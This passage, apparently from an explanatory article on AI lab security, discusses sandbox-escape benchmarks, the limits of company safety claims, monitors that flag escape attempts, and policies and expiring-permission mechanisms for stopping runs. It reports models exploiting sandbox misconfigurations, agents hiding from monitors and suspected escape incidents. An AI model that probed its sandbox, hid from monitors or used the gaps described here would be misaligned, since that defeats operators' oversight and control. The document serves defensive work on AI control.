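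No outside organisation has fully checked this work. Diario TI describes OpenAI's publication as the company's own technical account and not a comprehensive independent audit, although public records of flaws and fixes support parts of it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research examined the system as it stood on and before July 21. Their review therefore does not verify the red-teaming described in October.

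OpenAI has made such tests part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation may continue. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about an activity's risk. OpenAI wrote in September that any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. However, it treats full safety cases like those in other safety-critical industries as a goal it has not reached.

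### Stating what the tests cover

Calling a boundary "tested" is of little use without saying what the test covered. SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can retrieve a protected file from the host's filesystem. A boundary that passes has kept the model away from that file under 18 known kinds of weakness. The result doesn't cover network exits, covert channels or the operator's access, so an accurate summary would claim only isolation from the host's files.

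Anthropic reported in its August account that automated monitors had examined transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It also reported that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and said it was still fixing them. The finding of no escapes depends on the monitors having recognised any that occurred, and it does not cover evaluations that ran outside Anthropic's own sandbox software.

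OpenAI's October conclusion, described earlier, covered only routes that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Shortening it to "no route to the internet" changes its meaning.

The company with the coding agent in the earlier example could publish a statement like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes can't connect directly to the internet | 50 forbidden connections tried before each run | Validated for the current image and network rules |
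| The package mirror offers no route out | Fetch tests passed, but no red team has attacked the mirror | Partly validated |
| The edge firewall holds if an attacker controls the host | Test scheduled in a copy of the cluster | Pending |
| Sandboxes on one host can't signal through the processor's cache | None | Not claimed |

Each row also needs a date, the tester's name, and the changes that would make it invalid. If the company adds a fifth permitted service next month, the first row may still be true, but the list will no longer describe every exit. Companies are most tempted to leave out the "not claimed" row, though customers may need it more than any other.

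### Who may stop a run

A test can show that a monitor detects an escape, but a person or an automated system still has to stop the workload. OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams when its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Under the 30-minute rule described earlier, OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

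The rule rightly calls for a pause when there is uncertainty, but its timing is slow for protecting small secrets. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, so a run could continue for about an hour even if everyone meets their targets.

Anthropic's classifier acts before a person is involved, which suits evaluations because they are easy to restart. Stopping a large training job is more disruptive because hundreds of machines may have to restart from the last checkpoint, and staff who expect most alerts to be false may hesitate to do it. If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a false alarm loses at most 30 minutes of computation plus the restart time, and the company can decide in advance to accept this loss.

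An operator can make early action cheaper by separating it into two stages. First, the system cuts the workload's network access and freezes it, which takes seconds and preserves its memory for investigators. Then a person decides whether to resume the run or end it. A reasonable policy might look like this:

| Event | Immediate action | Time for a person to decide | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
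| The workload reaches a forbidden destination | Cut the network and freeze the workload | 30 minutes | End the run and keep the evidence |
| A monitor reports a likely escape attempt | Cut the network and freeze the workload | 30 minutes | End the run and keep the evidence |
| The monitoring system stops reporting | Cut the network | 10 minutes | Freeze the workload |
| Activity is unusual but permitted | Alert the engineer on duty | 30 minutes | Freeze the workload |

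These times are illustrative. An inference server needs a different policy because freezing it interrupts every customer. If one agent misbehaves, the operator can stop that agent's loop and sandbox and leave the server running. If the server itself appears compromised, the operator should block its outbound access and accept the interruption.

One person on duty should have the authority to stop any run without permission from the team that owns it. That team may have worked on the run for weeks and has the strongest motive to believe an alert is false. Restarting should require two people, at least one from outside the team. The person on duty also needs to see earlier warnings. The leaders handling OpenAI's July outage did not recognize the significance of one from late May.

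When an outside company runs the test, the contract should state who can stop it at any hour. The model's developer can usually cut off access to the model, while the outside company controls the sandbox and network. Cutting off access stops the model from making new decisions, but a program it has already started may keep running, so both companies need to act.

A stop should also extend beyond the workload that caused the alert. That workload's credentials may be in use elsewhere, and other runs of the same model may have found the same route across the boundary. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found suspicious transcripts, before it had confirmed any of the three incidents.

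The stop mechanism may fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did on September 20, when the run continued for about two and a half hours. A "stop" command works only if it arrives, so a safer design gives each run a network permission that expires every few minutes, which the monitoring system renews only while everything appears normal. If the monitor crashes, the command gets lost or nobody answers the alert, the permission runs out and the host closes the connection. The host or a separate network device has to enforce the expiry so that the workload can't change it. Operators should test this by raising an alert at night and arranging for nobody to answer.
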